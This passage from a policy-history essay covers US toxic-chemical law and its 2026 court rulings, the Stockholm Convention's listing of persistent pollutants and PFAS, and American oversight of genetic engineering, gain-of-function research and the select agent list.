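| Chemicals already on sale | The EPA had no duty to review them | The EPA must review them in order of priority, with deadlines |
| Costs | Part of deciding whether a risk was unreasonable | Relevant only to the choice of restriction |
| Choice of restriction | The least burdensome that gave adequate protection | Enough to remove the unreasonable risk |
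| New chemicals | Companies could sell them unless the EPA objected in time | Companies need an EPA decision first |
| Safety tests | The EPA usually had to write a formal rule | The EPA can issue an order |
| State restrictions | States were mostly free to act until the EPA did | Federal law blocks more of them, sometimes while the EPA is still evaluating a chemical |

The states' narrow rules helped to produce a stronger national law by making the lack of a national standard expensive for industry. The 1976 Act may have contributed mainly by being weak, which left a gap for the states to fill. In the bargain that produced the stronger law, states gave up some of their freedom to regulate ahead of the EPA, which made the same route harder to use again.

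Rothschild thinks the Democrats asked for the wrong change. If the asbestos ban was defeated because the evidence on health benefits was poor, removing cost considerations from one stage of the decision would not prevent another defeat. The reform also kept the substantial-evidence test.

### The amended Act in late 2026

At first the reform seemed to work. In 2024 the EPA issued major restrictions on five chemicals, as many as it had managed between 1976 and 2005. They were four solvents and chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. By December 2026 only the asbestos rule looked fairly secure.

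That rule phases out the remaining uses of chrysotile, such as brakes, gaskets and equipment for making chlorine, over periods ranging from months to years. The EPA began to reconsider the rule in 2025 but dropped the effort that July. Chemical industry associations sued because they thought the rule was too strict, while a union and several health groups thought it was too weak.

On 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit, which had overturned the 1989 ban, dismissed every challenge to the new one in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026). No challenger had properly shown standing, meaning an injury that entitled it to sue, so the judges did not consider whether the EPA's evidence was good enough. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) calls this the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal. The ban came 45 years after the EPA first announced its plans, and it does not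 address the asbestos already in buildings. Olin, one of the few companies affected, had dropped its own suit in May and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA’s Chrysotile Asbestos Rule* (2026), was asking the EPA for two more years.

On 15 September, the Fifth Circuit struck down the EPA's restrictions on methylene chloride, a paint stripper whose fumes have killed dozens of people, and the risk finding behind them (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*). The EPA had found an unreasonable risk in 47 of the 53 uses it examined. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) interprets the ruling as a warning that the EPA needs a very strong justification for discounting any evidence that does not support its decision. This fits Rothschild's diagnosis, since the agency lost over its evidence of risk even though it no longer had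 to weigh costs at that stage.

The other three solvent rules are also unsettled. In August 2026, states were still defending the trichloroethylene rule in court. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* reports that the EPA plans to amend the other two and still has to propose rules for fourteen more chemicals. The EPA has lost in court for regulating too little as well as too much. Another appeals court sent back its rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because the agency lacked evidence for leaving some kinds of exposure unregulated.

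Republicans in Congress have drafted changes that would narrow the Act. The EPA must now consider uses of a chemical that it can reasonably foresee. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion draft of legislation to modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would limit this to uses that are "more likely than not". Congress put off these changes before the midterm elections and extended the EPA's power to charge companies fees for its work on chemicals, but only until 11 December 2026. In *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) thought in November that the outgoing Congress might renew the fees but would probably not change the rest of the law.

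### How the Stockholm list grows

Persistent organic pollutants are carbon-based chemicals that break down very slowly, build up in animals and travel long distances. People in the Arctic have high levels of some of them in their blood, although nobody made or used much of them nearby. The Stockholm Convention originally covered 12 of these chemicals, known as the "dirty dozen", including DDT, PCBs and dioxins. Many rich countries had already banned or restricted most of the 12, so the first step was relatively easy for them. The negotiators knew the list was incomplete, and they included a procedure in the treaty for adding more chemicals.

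Any member country can propose a chemical. A committee of 31 government-appointed experts then reviews it in three stages before the member countries decide by vote or consensus.

1. In screening, the committee checks whether the chemical is persistent, builds up in living things, travels far and causes harm. The treaty gives numerical guides, such as a half-life of more than two months in water or a concentration in aquatic animals over 5,000 times that in the water around them. The committee can also accept other evidence.
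2. In the risk profile, it judges whether the chemical's spread is likely to do enough harm to justify global action. Under the treaty, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to stop.
3. In the risk management evaluation, it looks at substitutes, costs and possible exemptions, and decides what to recommend.

The UK government's *Persistent organic pollutants (POPs) policy information* gives the dates for one recent case, medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which companies add to plastics. The chemicals passed screening in January 2022 and the risk profile stage that September. The committee finished its management evaluation in October 2023, and the parties listed them in May 2025. Each stage usually has to wait for the committee's annual meeting, and the parties meet only every two years.

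The Stockholm Convention listed 34 pollutants and had 186 parties at the end of 2024, according to Taiwan's government. Three additions in 2025 brought the list to 37. The United States signed the convention in 2001 but has never ratified it.

A company cannot sue the review committee, which is one reason the list grew while the American law stalled. Governments can still protect an industry by negotiating exemptions or by opting out of a new listing, which the Montreal Protocol does not allow for its adjustments. According to Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention*, the number of exemptions rose from seven to 22 during the 2025 talks in which the parties agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos, a pesticide linked to serious health effects. IISD's *BRS COPs Protect Health and Environment by Making Visible the Invisible*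 reports that, days later, many of the same governments could not agree even to share information about trade in chlorpyrifos under a separate treaty.

### Fluorinated chemicals, one group at a time

PFAS, often called forever chemicals, are the hardest test of this procedure. There are thousands of them, and companies use them in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing, firefighting foam and electronics. Their carbon-fluorine bonds are among the strongest in organic chemistry, so many PFAS hardly break down, and most of the others turn into PFAS that persist. The parties to the Stockholm Convention have listed four groups of PFAS so far.

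| Group | Proposed | Listed |
|---|---|---|
| PFOS | By Sweden, 2005 | 2009 |
| PFOA | By the European Union, 2015 | 2019 |
| PFHxS | By Norway, 2017 | 2022 |
| Long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids | By Canada, 2021 | 2025 |

Four or five years is not very slow for a treaty with 186 members, and the longer delay came before anyone made a proposal. 3M, the main producer of PFOS, announced in 2000 that it would stop making the chemical after finding it in the blood of people all over the world. Sweden proposed listing it five years later, and the 2009 listing still allowed many uses. In 2006, eight large companies agreed with the EPA to phase out PFOA by 2015, the year the European Union proposed it for listing. By the time the parties acted, the largest Western producers had mostly left the market, though factories elsewhere had not.

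Listing one group of chemicals can also encourage companies to switch to a closely related one. Some manufacturers replaced PFOS with PFHxS, which has a shorter carbon chain and stays even longer in the human body. Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins were a common substitute for the short-chain ones, which the parties listed in 2017. Producers can sell a substitute like these for years before the parties list it too.

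The obvious remedy is to regulate a whole class at once. The present listings already do this in part, because each covers salts and related compounds, and the listing for long-chain acids covers those with 9 to 21 carbon atoms. In January 2023 five European governments proposed restricting about 10,000 PFAS across the European Union, with exemptions for uses that are hard to replace. Companies would then have to justify an exemption, whereas under the Stockholm procedure governments have to make the case for restricting each group.

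The main objection to regulating PFAS as a class is that they vary greatly. Some are gases, some dissolve in water and some are solid plastics used in surgical implants. Their toxic effects differ, and most have too little data to assess. Manufacturers argue that a rule for the whole class would ban useful materials without any evidence of harm. Supporters reply that persistence is reason enough, because if a persistent chemical turns out to be harmful, people will remain exposed to it long after production stops.

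The supporters have the better argument for uses that are easy to replace, such as waterproofing a casual jacket, but the case for judging each use separately is much stronger for a heart valve or a computer chip. A class-wide rule with exemptions allows for both, but officials have to assess many exemptions, and the European proposal's assessment ran into 2026.

Congress banned a whole class of chemicals as early as 1976, when one provision covered all 209 PCBs. That was politically easier because one American company made almost all of them and was already leaving the business. A similar rule on PFAS would probably be hard to defend under the Toxic Substances Control Act, given how closely judges have examined the EPA's evidence on single chemicals. Even collecting information is contentious. In October 2023 the EPA issued a rule requiring companies to report on the PFAS they had made or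 imported since 2011, but it has repeatedly delayed the deadline. The Senate let another delay stand in August 2026 (Borst, 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*).

### More chemicals than anyone can assess

Some scientists think the total number and volume of chemicals is a danger in its own right. They use the planetary boundaries framework, which sets limits on how far people can safely alter the Earth's main systems. One of its nine boundaries covers "novel entities", meaning synthetic chemicals, plastics and other things people have introduced into the environment. For years nobody could agree how to measure this boundary.

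*Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* (Persson, Carney Almroth and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way around the problem. It argues that society has crossed the boundary because companies produce and release chemicals faster than governments can assess and monitor them. Worldwide chemical production has grown about fiftyfold since 1950. Companies have registered around 350,000 chemicals and mixtures for use, and the identities of tens of thousands are confidential or only vaguely described.

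The comparison with regulatory capacity is hard to dispute. The Stockholm parties have added 25 entries in 24 years, and the EPA has spent the decade since its reform on a few dozen of the chemicals in its inventory. It is less clear that this amounts to crossing a planetary boundary. Scientists can estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes, but Persson and colleagues offer no comparable estimate of how much chemical production would cause a global disaster. Because their boundary is defined by regulatory capacity, it would move if governments hired more toxicologists, even if the chemicals in the environment stayed the same.

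Tonnage and the number of registrations are also poor measures of danger. Companies no longer sell some of the 350,000 registered chemicals, and make others only in tiny amounts. A few tonnes of one chemical can do more harm than a million tonnes of another. *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson, Steffen and colleagues, 2023) went further and set the limit at zero untested chemicals released. By that definition, society had crossed the boundary long before anyone proposed it. Both papers make a strong case for more testing and fewer releases, but neither shows that a catastrophe is near.

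An earlier paper by Persson and other colleagues, *Confronting Unknown Planetary Boundary Threats from Chemical Pollution* (2013), gives a more useful description of the extreme risk. A chemical would pose this risk only if it disrupted a vital Earth process, nobody noticed until the problem was global, and the effect was very hard to reverse. CFCs came close to meeting all three conditions.

Neither regime has widened to search for the next chemical of that kind. The American Act defined risk broadly enough that officials could in theory have done so from the start, but the EPA has spent most of its effort on well-known poisons and cancer risks. The Stockholm regime addressed a global danger from the start and has mostly strengthened since, by adding chemicals that spread and accumulate much as the first 12 did. The committee has sometimes stretched its criteria. For example, when it reviewed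 UV-328, a plastic additive that the parties listed in 2023, it accepted that a chemical can travel the world inside floating plastic.

The criteria may fit some global pollutants badly. Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), a very small PFAS, is accumulating in rain, rivers and drinking water, and no natural process is known to remove it quickly. One growing source is the breakdown of the newest refrigerants, which companies are adopting as they phase out HFCs. TFA would be hard to list as a persistent organic pollutant because it doesn't build up in animals as PFOS does. *The Global Threat from the Irreversible Accumulation of Trifluoroacetic Acid (TFA)* (Arp, Gredelj and colleagues, 2024) argues that it meets the conditions for a planetary threat, but experts who advise the Montreal Protocol's members have judged the risk from present and expected levels to be very small.

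## Genetic engineering: from laboratory accidents to pandemic research

Companies had sold most industrial chemicals for years before any regulator looked at them. In 1974, by contrast, some of the scientists inventing genetic engineering asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments, even though the work had not yet hurt anyone. Two years later, the US government issued rules to prevent laboratory accidents with engineered organisms.

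A larger danger was that scientists might make a germ capable of causing a pandemic, or publish instructions that others could misuse. American policy did not address this directly until 2012. The government now refuses to fund the most dangerous experiments, but no general law stops a privately funded laboratory from doing them, a gap that dates from the 1970s.

### The pause and the Asilomar conference

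Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1973 researchers in California put such DNA into *E. coli*, and the bacteria copied it whenever they divided. Because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, some biologists worried that bacteria carrying a toxin gene or part of a tumour virus might escape on a technician's hands and spread. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed a plan to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli* after colleagues objected.

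In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxin genes or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines. The pause was voluntary, but nobody is known to have broken it.

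The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues record in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that 155 people attended, including 21 journalists. The organisers mostly invited people who were doing such research, planned to do it or could help judge its hazards.

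The participants agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* describes four levels of containment. Researchers at the lowest level wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench. Those at the highest level worked behind air locks, showered on the way out and treated all waste and exhaust air. Riskier experiments also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, as a biological barrier.

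A few experiments were to wait, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous germs. The participants expected the rules to be strictest at the start and to change as people learned more.

### What the organisers left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and biological warfare. The discussion was overwhelmingly about accidents, though one session covered ethical and legal concerns. Lawyers at that session warned that an injured technician could sue the scientists, which reportedly made many of the scientists keener on rules.

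Berg later defended the choice. The meeting lasted less than four days, gene therapy was still far off, and the participants had an immediate decision to make about their own experiments. He expected other people to deal with the remaining issues as they became more pressing.

This is a good defence for leaving out gene therapy, but a weaker one for leaving out weapons. The conference's own working group on plasmids (small rings of DNA that carry new genes into bacteria) had written that military use might be the greatest hazard, and had called for a treaty against it. So the larger danger was already known, and the organisers set it aside to get an agreement.

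Historians have been more critical than the participants. Susan Wright argues that the scientists turned the political question of who should control a powerful technology, and for what purposes, into a technical question about containment that only they were qualified to answer. This also helped them avoid outside control. The invitation list supports Wright's argument, as does the handling of a proposal on how to check that laboratories obeyed the rules. Berg and colleagues report that the participants never discussed it, and the organisers left it out of the final statement because it mainly concerned American institutions. The organisers did attach an outline of a monitoring system to their report to the National Academy of Sciences.

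But a broader conference might well have produced no agreement. The participants knew a lot about bacteria but very little about arms control, and governments had already negotiated a treaty on biological weapons.

### A weapons treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on 26 March 1975, four weeks after Asilomar. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins for hostile purposes, whatever their origin, so it applied to engineered organisms from the start. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it had no inspectorate. The Soviet Union, which had helped draft it, went on to secretly build the largest biological weapons programme in history.

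Biological weapons programmes are harder to inspect than nuclear ones. IAEA inspectors can weigh plutonium and look for a shortfall, but a few bacteria can grow into a large stock within days, and the equipment used to grow them can also make vaccines. In 1995 governments nevertheless began negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required countries to submit declarations and allow visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch violators and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectors.

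The treaty prohibits hostile work, and the Asilomar principles were meant to prevent accidents in peaceful work. Neither dealt with dual-use research, meaning legitimate work whose results someone could also use to cause serious harm. Richard Novick, a member of the plasmid group, tried to narrow the gap in 1982 by asking the NIH's advisory committee to add a ban on weapons work to its guidelines, but the committee declined.

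### How the 1976 guidelines worked

The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They gave most experiments two ratings, one for the laboratory, from P1 to P4, and one for how weak the bacteria were, from EK1 to EK3. Researchers could sometimes use a lower-rated laboratory if they used weaker bacteria. For example, they could clone random pieces of DNA from monkeys or apes in either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with the weaker EK3 bacteria. A strain qualified as EK2 if fewer than one in 100 million of its bacteria would pass on the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned some experiments, including most of those that Asilomar had deferred.

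Each institution had to set up a committee, later called an institutional biosafety committee, to check its laboratories and training. From 1978, these committees had to include at least two members from outside the institution. At the national level, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met in public to advise the NIH on difficult cases and changes to the rules.

Because the NIH is a funding agency, its main sanction was to take away grants. An institution with NIH money had to follow the guidelines in all its recombinant DNA work, whoever paid for the project. Other federal agencies adopted the same rules for the research they supported. A company with no federal money could ignore the rules, although most early biotechnology firms said they complied.

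### Why Congress never passed a law

Local politicians were the first to object to this arrangement. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some recombinant DNA research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A panel of residents with no expertise in the field heard evidence for months, then recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra precautions. The city's 1977 ordinance applied to every laboratory in Cambridge, including private ones.

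Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977, some of which would have extended the guidelines to private industry. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent national commission. Biologists who had supported the guidelines lobbied hard against a law, which they feared would be rigid and slow to change. They also had new evidence that the risks were smaller than they had thought. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that autumn, and by the end of 1978 the effort to pass a law had failed.

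The guidelines may have helped crowd out a law, since opponents could point to a working system and ask what a statute would add. But fear of the technology was fading quickly, and it might have faded just as fast without any guidelines. Britain avoided the gap in 1978 by using an existing workplace safety law to require every laboratory, public or private, to notify the authorities before it began genetic engineering. American officials had no statute that clearly covered the research, and Congress didn't pass one.

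### Learning or forgetting?

The guidelines became looser almost immediately. In 1977 infectious disease specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was so poorly adapted to the gut that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to make it cause an epidemic. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then tested one of the most worrying cases. Working in a maximum-containment laboratory, they put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less able to infect the animals than the virus itself.

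The NIH relaxed its rules in stages between 1978 and 1982, until most experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice. In 1981 Baltimore and another scientist proposed making the whole system voluntary. The advisory committee refused, so the local committees and the funding condition stayed in place.

Relaxing the guidelines made sense for the harm they addressed. Asilomar had called for such revisions, and researchers had done experiments that justified this one. Nobody has since traced an epidemic to the routine gene cloning that people feared in 1975. Keeping the original rules would have slowed the development of products such as engineered insulin for no good reason.

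But the evidence concerned a weak strain of gut bacteria, so it was of little use for predicting what would happen if a skilled team deliberately enhanced an influenza virus. As the bans disappeared, the NIH also lost much of its practice in deciding whether an experiment should take place at all. This reduced its capacity to review experiments, but perhaps not the protection it provided, because the national committee had never regularly assessed deliberate misuse. The later history of gene therapy suggests that the committee could have learned to do so.

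In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval, and the NIH took away some of his grants. Over the next few years the NIH extended its guidelines to human gene therapy. Its advisory committee added lawyers and ethicists to its reviews, and debated each proposal in public before the first approved treatment began in 1990. Gene therapy, one of the two subjects that Baltimore had ruled out at Asilomar, was now part of the committee's main work. The rules had expanded to cover a new kind of harm, although it threatened individual patients and not whole populations. This expansion was relatively easy because the researchers worked at universities with NIH grants and used the technique that the guidelines already covered.

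The committee's role shrank again. In 1997 the NIH gave up its power to approve gene therapy trials, leaving that to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Two years later Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a trial. Investigators found that researchers using similar viruses had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious problems to the NIH. NIH (2018) proposed to end the committee's review of these trials and focus the guidelines on biosafety, and the NIH made the change final in 2019. By then the FDA had decades of experience with gene therapy, so patients probably lost little, but the government lost a public forum for debating new kinds of biological experiments while it was struggling to oversee research on pandemic viruses.

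### The larger danger returns

In January 2001, Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive for mice reported an accident. They had added a single mouse gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, and the new virus killed even some vaccinated mice. Mousepox doesn't infect people, so the main worry was that somebody might try the same thing with smallpox, rather than containment. That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States.

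By 2004, a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink had recommended how to handle such research. The Fink report listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved closer review, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a germ easier to transmit. It proposed using the existing system, with local biosafety committees screening experiments first and the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee handling the hard cases. It also called for a new national board.

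The government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity but did not give the old committees the new duty. The board could only advise. In 2007 it proposed a system of local review, but little came of it for nearly five years.

The controversy over H5N1 bird flu ended that delay. The virus first passed directly from poultry to people in Hong Kong in 1997. By 2011 it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers showing how it might spread between people.

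Fouchier's team made three changes to the virus's genes and then passed it from ferret to ferret ten times. Ferrets catch flu much as people do. By the end, the virus could travel through the air to animals in neighbouring cages. Kawaoka's team put a mutated H5 protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, on a flu virus from the 2009 pandemic, and the resulting virus also spread between ferrets. The animals that caught either virus through the air survived, but nobody could be sure how either virus would affect people.

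In December 2011 the advisory board recommended that the journals leave out the methods. Flu researchers declared a voluntary pause, which lasted a year. In March 2012, after both teams revised their papers and officials failed to find a practical way to share the details only with people who needed them, the board reversed its position. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. The journals published both in full.

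The NIH had funded both teams, and both had worked in high-containment laboratories with the required safety approvals. The safety system had worked as intended, but it covered only whether the virus could escape. No rule required anyone to consider beforehand whether the experiment was worth doing or whether the results would be safe to publish, and the board saw the papers only after the viruses had been created.

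### Five policies in fourteen years

The government issued its first dual-use policy in March 2012, while the argument continued. The policy directed federal agencies to look for seven kinds of experiment on 15 named germs and toxins. A companion policy in 2014 required research institutions to carry out similar reviews.

The next change followed a run of laboratory accidents in 2014. Government scientists may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH storeroom. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and that October the Obama administration paused funding for projects of this kind that seemed likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In 2017 the first Trump administration replaced the pause with a framework under which a panel in the health department reviewed the riskiest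 proposals. Only a handful reached the panel, because funding officials first had to decide that a project met a narrow definition. Reason (2025) reports critics' long-standing complaint that none of these policies restricted the most dangerous experiments.

Covid-19 made the issue far more political. Nobody has established whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, but many people came to believe that it had, and that American grants had supported risky work in Wuhan. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The order set a 120-day deadline for the new policy, but the policy took more than 14 months.

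| Step | What it took from the 1976 system | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fink report, 2004 | A plan to use the local biosafety committees and the NIH's national committee | It had no legal force |
| Dual-use policies, 2012 and 2014 | Funding conditions; institutions could use their biosafety committees as review bodies | Unlisted germs; laboratories with no federal money |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Control through grants | Other viruses; privately funded work |
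| Review framework, 2017 | Control through grants | Projects that officials did not refer; privately funded work |
| Combined policy, 2024 | Funding conditions and institutional review | Laboratories with no federal money |
| Ban on funding, 2026 | Funding conditions; advice to include biosafety committee members in reviews | Laboratories with no federal money; most purely computational work |

Each policy therefore reused part of the older system, which probably saved time. A university that already had a committee for reviewing experiments could add a second question more easily than start from nothing. The timing of the expansion was mostly due to pressure from the anthrax letters, the ferret experiments, the accidents of 2014 and the pandemic, not to the 1976 guidelines.

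The early choice to attach safety rules to grants also left a lasting gap in coverage. Officials could add new conditions without asking Congress, so they kept doing that, and each time they left out the laboratories that did not depend on grants. This is lock-in, though political convenience sustained it as much as habit did.

### The rule in late 2026

The current rule, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), forbids federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" at home or abroad. The ban covers research that meets two tests. The research must aim at, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a germ more transmissible, able to infect new hosts or resistant to treatment. It must also be able to cause serious harm to society, such as a surge of patients that hospitals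 cannot handle.

The seven outcomes closely follow the 2012 policy, but officials have dropped the list of 15 germs and toxins. The new definition covers any biological agent that can harm people, animals or plants, including newly created ones such as mirror organisms.

Research that might meet the definition, but won't necessarily, must go through several reviews. The lead scientist declares the risk, a committee of at least five experts at the institution assesses it, and a single national board makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The researchers must also change the experiment so that it doesn't become dangerous. The new policy covers whether an experiment should be done at all, while the 1976 guidelines covered how to do it safely. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

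In practice, the May 2025 order still governs the borderline cases. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, keeps projects that officials have flagged on hold until the agency issues its own requirements. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to publish their guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for its researchers with notices up to 16 November, still describes the projects as paused. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees.

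Many microbiologists think the ban is too broad. The American Society for Microbiology warns that it could weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will cause confusion. Their worry is reasonable. To test a vaccine, scientists often adapt a virus to mice, which changes the animals it can infect. Whether that counts as dangerous will depend on how reviewers interpret the phrase about harm to society.

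The benefits of the riskiest work are also in dispute. *High Risk Research* (2026), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found broad agreement that such research can endanger the public through an accident or a deliberate release, but not on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. The research had, however, added to knowledge of how germs infect people. If the direct benefits are that uncertain, a strict rule for a small number of experiments seems justified, but officials still have to keep that number small.

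### The laboratories outside the rules

The July policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research in the United States would need a new law. For now, a working group has been asked to look at options for privately funded work. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must report once a year any dangerous or potentially dangerous projects that have other sponsors, but the funding ban doesn't cover those projects. The policy only encourages institutions with no federal money to make equivalent checks, and warns that neglecting them could harm a future application for funds.

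The select agent rules, which control access to certain listed germs and toxins, apply to private laboratories too, but a company can still work with a germ that is not on the list. GAO has repeatedly recommended a single federal body to assess the combined risks of high-containment laboratories, including private ones, but the government had not created one by the end of 2025. Senators and representatives introduced bills on research funding and its oversight in 2025, but those would also work through federal grants.

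The NIH is meanwhile trying to replace the 1976 guidelines, which NIH (2026) calls the foundation of biosafety practice for 50 years. Because the guidelines have always applied to a technique, a laboratory that puts a harmless gene into a harmless bacterium may have to register the work, while one that grows a dangerous natural virus may fall outside them altogether. This made sense in 1976, when people feared the technique itself. The NIH added synthetic DNA in 2013 but has otherwise kept the original scope.

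NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes to cover all laboratory research with biological hazards to human health, including natural germs, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins). Its definition of genetic modification includes repeated passage from one host to another, the method Fouchier's team used in the second half of its experiment. Local committees would remain central to the system, with at least five members and two outsiders. One member could approve low-risk experiments on behalf of the others, which the present guidelines do not allow. NIH (2026), comparing the old and new rules, adds that institutions would have to publish all their incident reports and that research on modified plants would no longer be covered.

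The proposal would be the broadest change to the guidelines since they began in 1976. Like the original guidelines, it mostly concerns accidents, and it leaves dual-use research mainly to the July policy. Comments closed on 19 October, and the NIH has not yet issued a final version.

The draft would apply to every relevant project at an institution that receives any NIH money, whoever pays for the project. Institutions that receive none would again be exempt, but the NIH has asked the public how it might encourage them to comply voluntarily.

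## Dangerous pathogens and ordered DNA: control by list

Most American rules on risky biology apply only to government-funded work, but the federal select agent programme covers every laboratory in the country. Anyone who wants to keep anthrax bacteria or foot-and-mouth virus needs its approval. The programme is list-based, meaning it regulates only the items named on a list. Like the Stockholm Convention's list of pollutants, it started small, but it expanded much faster. In 1996 it covered only the movement of dangerous germs between laboratories. By 2002 Congress had extended it to possession and required background checks for staff.

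The list covers only what officials have thought to name. This limit has become a bigger problem now that biologists can order custom-made DNA, and some may eventually be able to build organisms unlike any that have existed.

### Plague by post

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist who had belonged to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post. The Federal Select Agent Program records that he was convicted of fraud because he had lied about why he wanted them. The purchase exposed a lack of controls. Laboratories did not have to register before exchanging human pathogens, and nobody had to report the exchange to the federal government, according to the program's *History of FSAP* (2023).

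Congress responded with a 1996 antiterrorism law that told the health department to list the germs and toxins that most threatened the public and to control their transfer. CDC (2010), the public health agency that runs much of the programme, also links the law to the Oklahoma City bombing. Microbiologists helped shape the details. *Pathogen Security*, a review of the rules, reports that their professional society asked more than 11,000 members for comments and that officials adopted many of the suggestions. Congress also insisted that scientists with a legitimate reason could still get the listed germs and toxins.

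The first list had 46 entries, and anyone who shipped or received anything on it had to register. But a laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped any did not have to register, so the government had no complete record of who held it.

### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism* puts the cost of cleaning contaminated offices at more than $23 million.

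This event led to two laws in less than a year. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred several groups, including people with serious criminal convictions, from handling select agents. In June 2002 a second law extended the rules on transfers to cover possession and use as well. Everyone with access now needs a security check. The laboratory requests access for a named person, who fills in a form and provides two sets of fingerprints for the FBI to review (*Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*). The 2002 law also covered germs that threaten crops and livestock, and the agriculture department published its first lists that August (Federal Register, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002*, 2005).

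The attack would almost certainly have led to a new law even if Harris had never ordered plague bacteria. The 1996 rule still helped, because officials already had a list, an office to run it and a procedure for registering laboratories. Most of the expansion strengthened existing controls rather than extending them to a new risk, since Congress had been worried about terrorism from the start. Adding agricultural diseases widened the controls modestly.

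The new laws were less well suited to the attack that prompted them. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines. Ivins died in 2008 without being tried, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, registration would not have stopped him, because he had permission to work with anthrax.

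In 2010 President Obama ordered an overhaul that led to a category, Tier 1, for the most dangerous agents. Laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents must assess whether employees are trustworthy before giving them access, and keep assessing them afterwards.

### How names join and leave the list

In October 2005 scientists announced that they had reconstructed the influenza virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. The health department added the reconstructed virus to the list that same month. A treaty would have taken years, but even with a list, the department acted only after scientists had made the virus.

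The list had grown to 79 agents by 2008, according to *Trimming tiers*, a paper on reducing the risks of select agents. The 2010 order directed officials to shorten it, and they cut it to 66. The 2002 law also requires them to review at least every two years whether each agent still belongs on the list, which gives some protection against lock-in.

Officials also have to judge whether control would do any good. They did not list the virus that causes Covid-19, which by 2020 was infecting people worldwide, but in 2021 they listed hybrids that combine it with features of the deadlier SARS virus from 2003. That entry describes a kind of laboratory modification, so it can cover a virus before anyone makes it.

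### What the rules cost

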